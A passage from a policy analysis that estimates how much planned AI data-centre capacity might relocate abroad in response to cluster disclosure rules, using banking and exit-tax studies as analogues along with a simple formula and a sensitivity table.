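| US greenhouse-gas reports | High for a factory | Comparison with rivals; future laws | Thousands of facilities | Other countries | Emissions fell |
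| China's mining ban | Low | Closure | Many miners | Limited by power | About half left; others hid |
| AI cluster reports | High once construction begins | Leaks; stricter rules later | A few large companies | Limited by power and chips | Unknown |

AI differs most from the banking studies in the cost of moving. A month's delay at a one-gigawatt site could cost about $317 million, whereas a depositor can usually send money abroad for a small fee. The difference is smaller before a company has chosen a site, and the exit-tax result is the nearest evidence on how much a moderate cost of leaving reduces the response to reporting rules.

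Tax evaders had broken the law, and a report could lead directly to a tax bill and a fine. A company with a lawful cluster faces no such penalty. It worries instead about leaks and future regulation, which are less certain but could involve far larger sums. The banking results therefore probably overstate the motive to avoid a confidential AI report, and could understate the motive to avoid one that everyone expects to lead to licensing.

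When thousands of savers respond to a reporting rule, their individual reasons average out, so an 11% fall is meaningful as a description of the group. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. With so few, one chief executive's decision could outweigh everything else in the data, and an average from another field is little help in predicting that decision.

Money can move from Switzerland to Singapore without new infrastructure, but a displaced AI cluster needs land, a grid connection and chips. The American licence rule of November 2026 limits where exporters can send those chips. A disclosure rule in a small country would leave most of the world's sites outside its reach, while one in the United States would leave far fewer because most of the world's AI computing power is there.

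### A cautious starting range

These differences can be turned into a rough estimate for a pure disclosure rule on large clusters. Let

m = b × e × f × r

- m is the share of planned new capacity that moves abroad because of the rule.
- b is the share that moved in the banking studies.
- e is 1 if moving the computers takes the owner outside the rule and 0 if it does not.
- f is the response that remains once moving is expensive, as a fraction of the response when it is cheap.
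- r is the share of the projects wanting to leave that can find power and chips elsewhere.

For the European, Californian and New York rules, e is essentially 0, so the predicted effect on location is also essentially 0, whatever the other numbers are. Under the 2023 US order, a change of ownership was a more likely response than relocation. The calculation below is for a rule that depends on where the computer is located, so e is 1.

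A reasonable starting value for b is 12%, with a range from 1% to 22%, close to the intervals in both banking studies. The exit-tax comparison gives a rough guide to f. The response was 3.0 points where leaving was cheap. Where leaving was expensive, the best estimate was slightly below zero, which would make f zero, but the upper end of the interval was about 1.0, so f could be as high as about 0.3. A starting value of 0.1 lies between these two values of f. No study gives a value for r, so 0.5 is a guess, with a range from 0.25 to 1.

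The starting values give 12% × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6% of planned capacity. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Share of new capacity that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, response in the banking studies | 1% | 22% | 0.05% to 1.1% |
| f, response left when moving is expensive | 0 | 0.3 | 0 to 1.8% |
| r, room elsewhere | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3% to 1.2% |
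| All three together | as above | as above | 0 to 6.6% |

A cautious starting range for the loss is therefore zero to about 7% of new capacity, with the most likely values below 1%. The upper end requires all three assumptions to be at their highest at once. Capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so a country that lost 7% of a year's additions would have about 5% less capacity than it otherwise would at the end of the year those sites were due to open.

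The estimate depends most on the fraction f, which reflects how hard it is to move. If moving an AI project were as easy as moving a bank deposit, f would be 1 and the estimate would rise from 0.6% to 6%. But f is also one of the least certain numbers, because an exit tax is only loosely comparable to a delayed data centre. Interviews with the people who choose sites, or records of the alternatives they seriously considered, would improve the estimate more than another study of bank accounts.

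The range assumes that AI companies fear a report as much as tax evaders do, which probably overstates their fear of a confidential survey. But b could exceed 22% if companies took the report to be the first step towards licensing. The formula covers only movement, so it would miss owners who split a cluster to stay below the threshold, transferred it to a subsidiary or did not report it.

With so few companies, the outcome will probably differ from the average. Suppose a country has 20 planned clusters of equal size, and each has an independent 0.6% chance of moving abroad because of the rule. The chance that none moves is 89%. If one does, the country loses 5% of its planned capacity, about eight times the average loss. At the top of the range, where each cluster has a 6.6% chance of moving, the chance that at least one moves is about 74%. One well-publicised departure would therefore be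 only weak evidence of a large effect, and a year without any would do little to show that the effect was zero.
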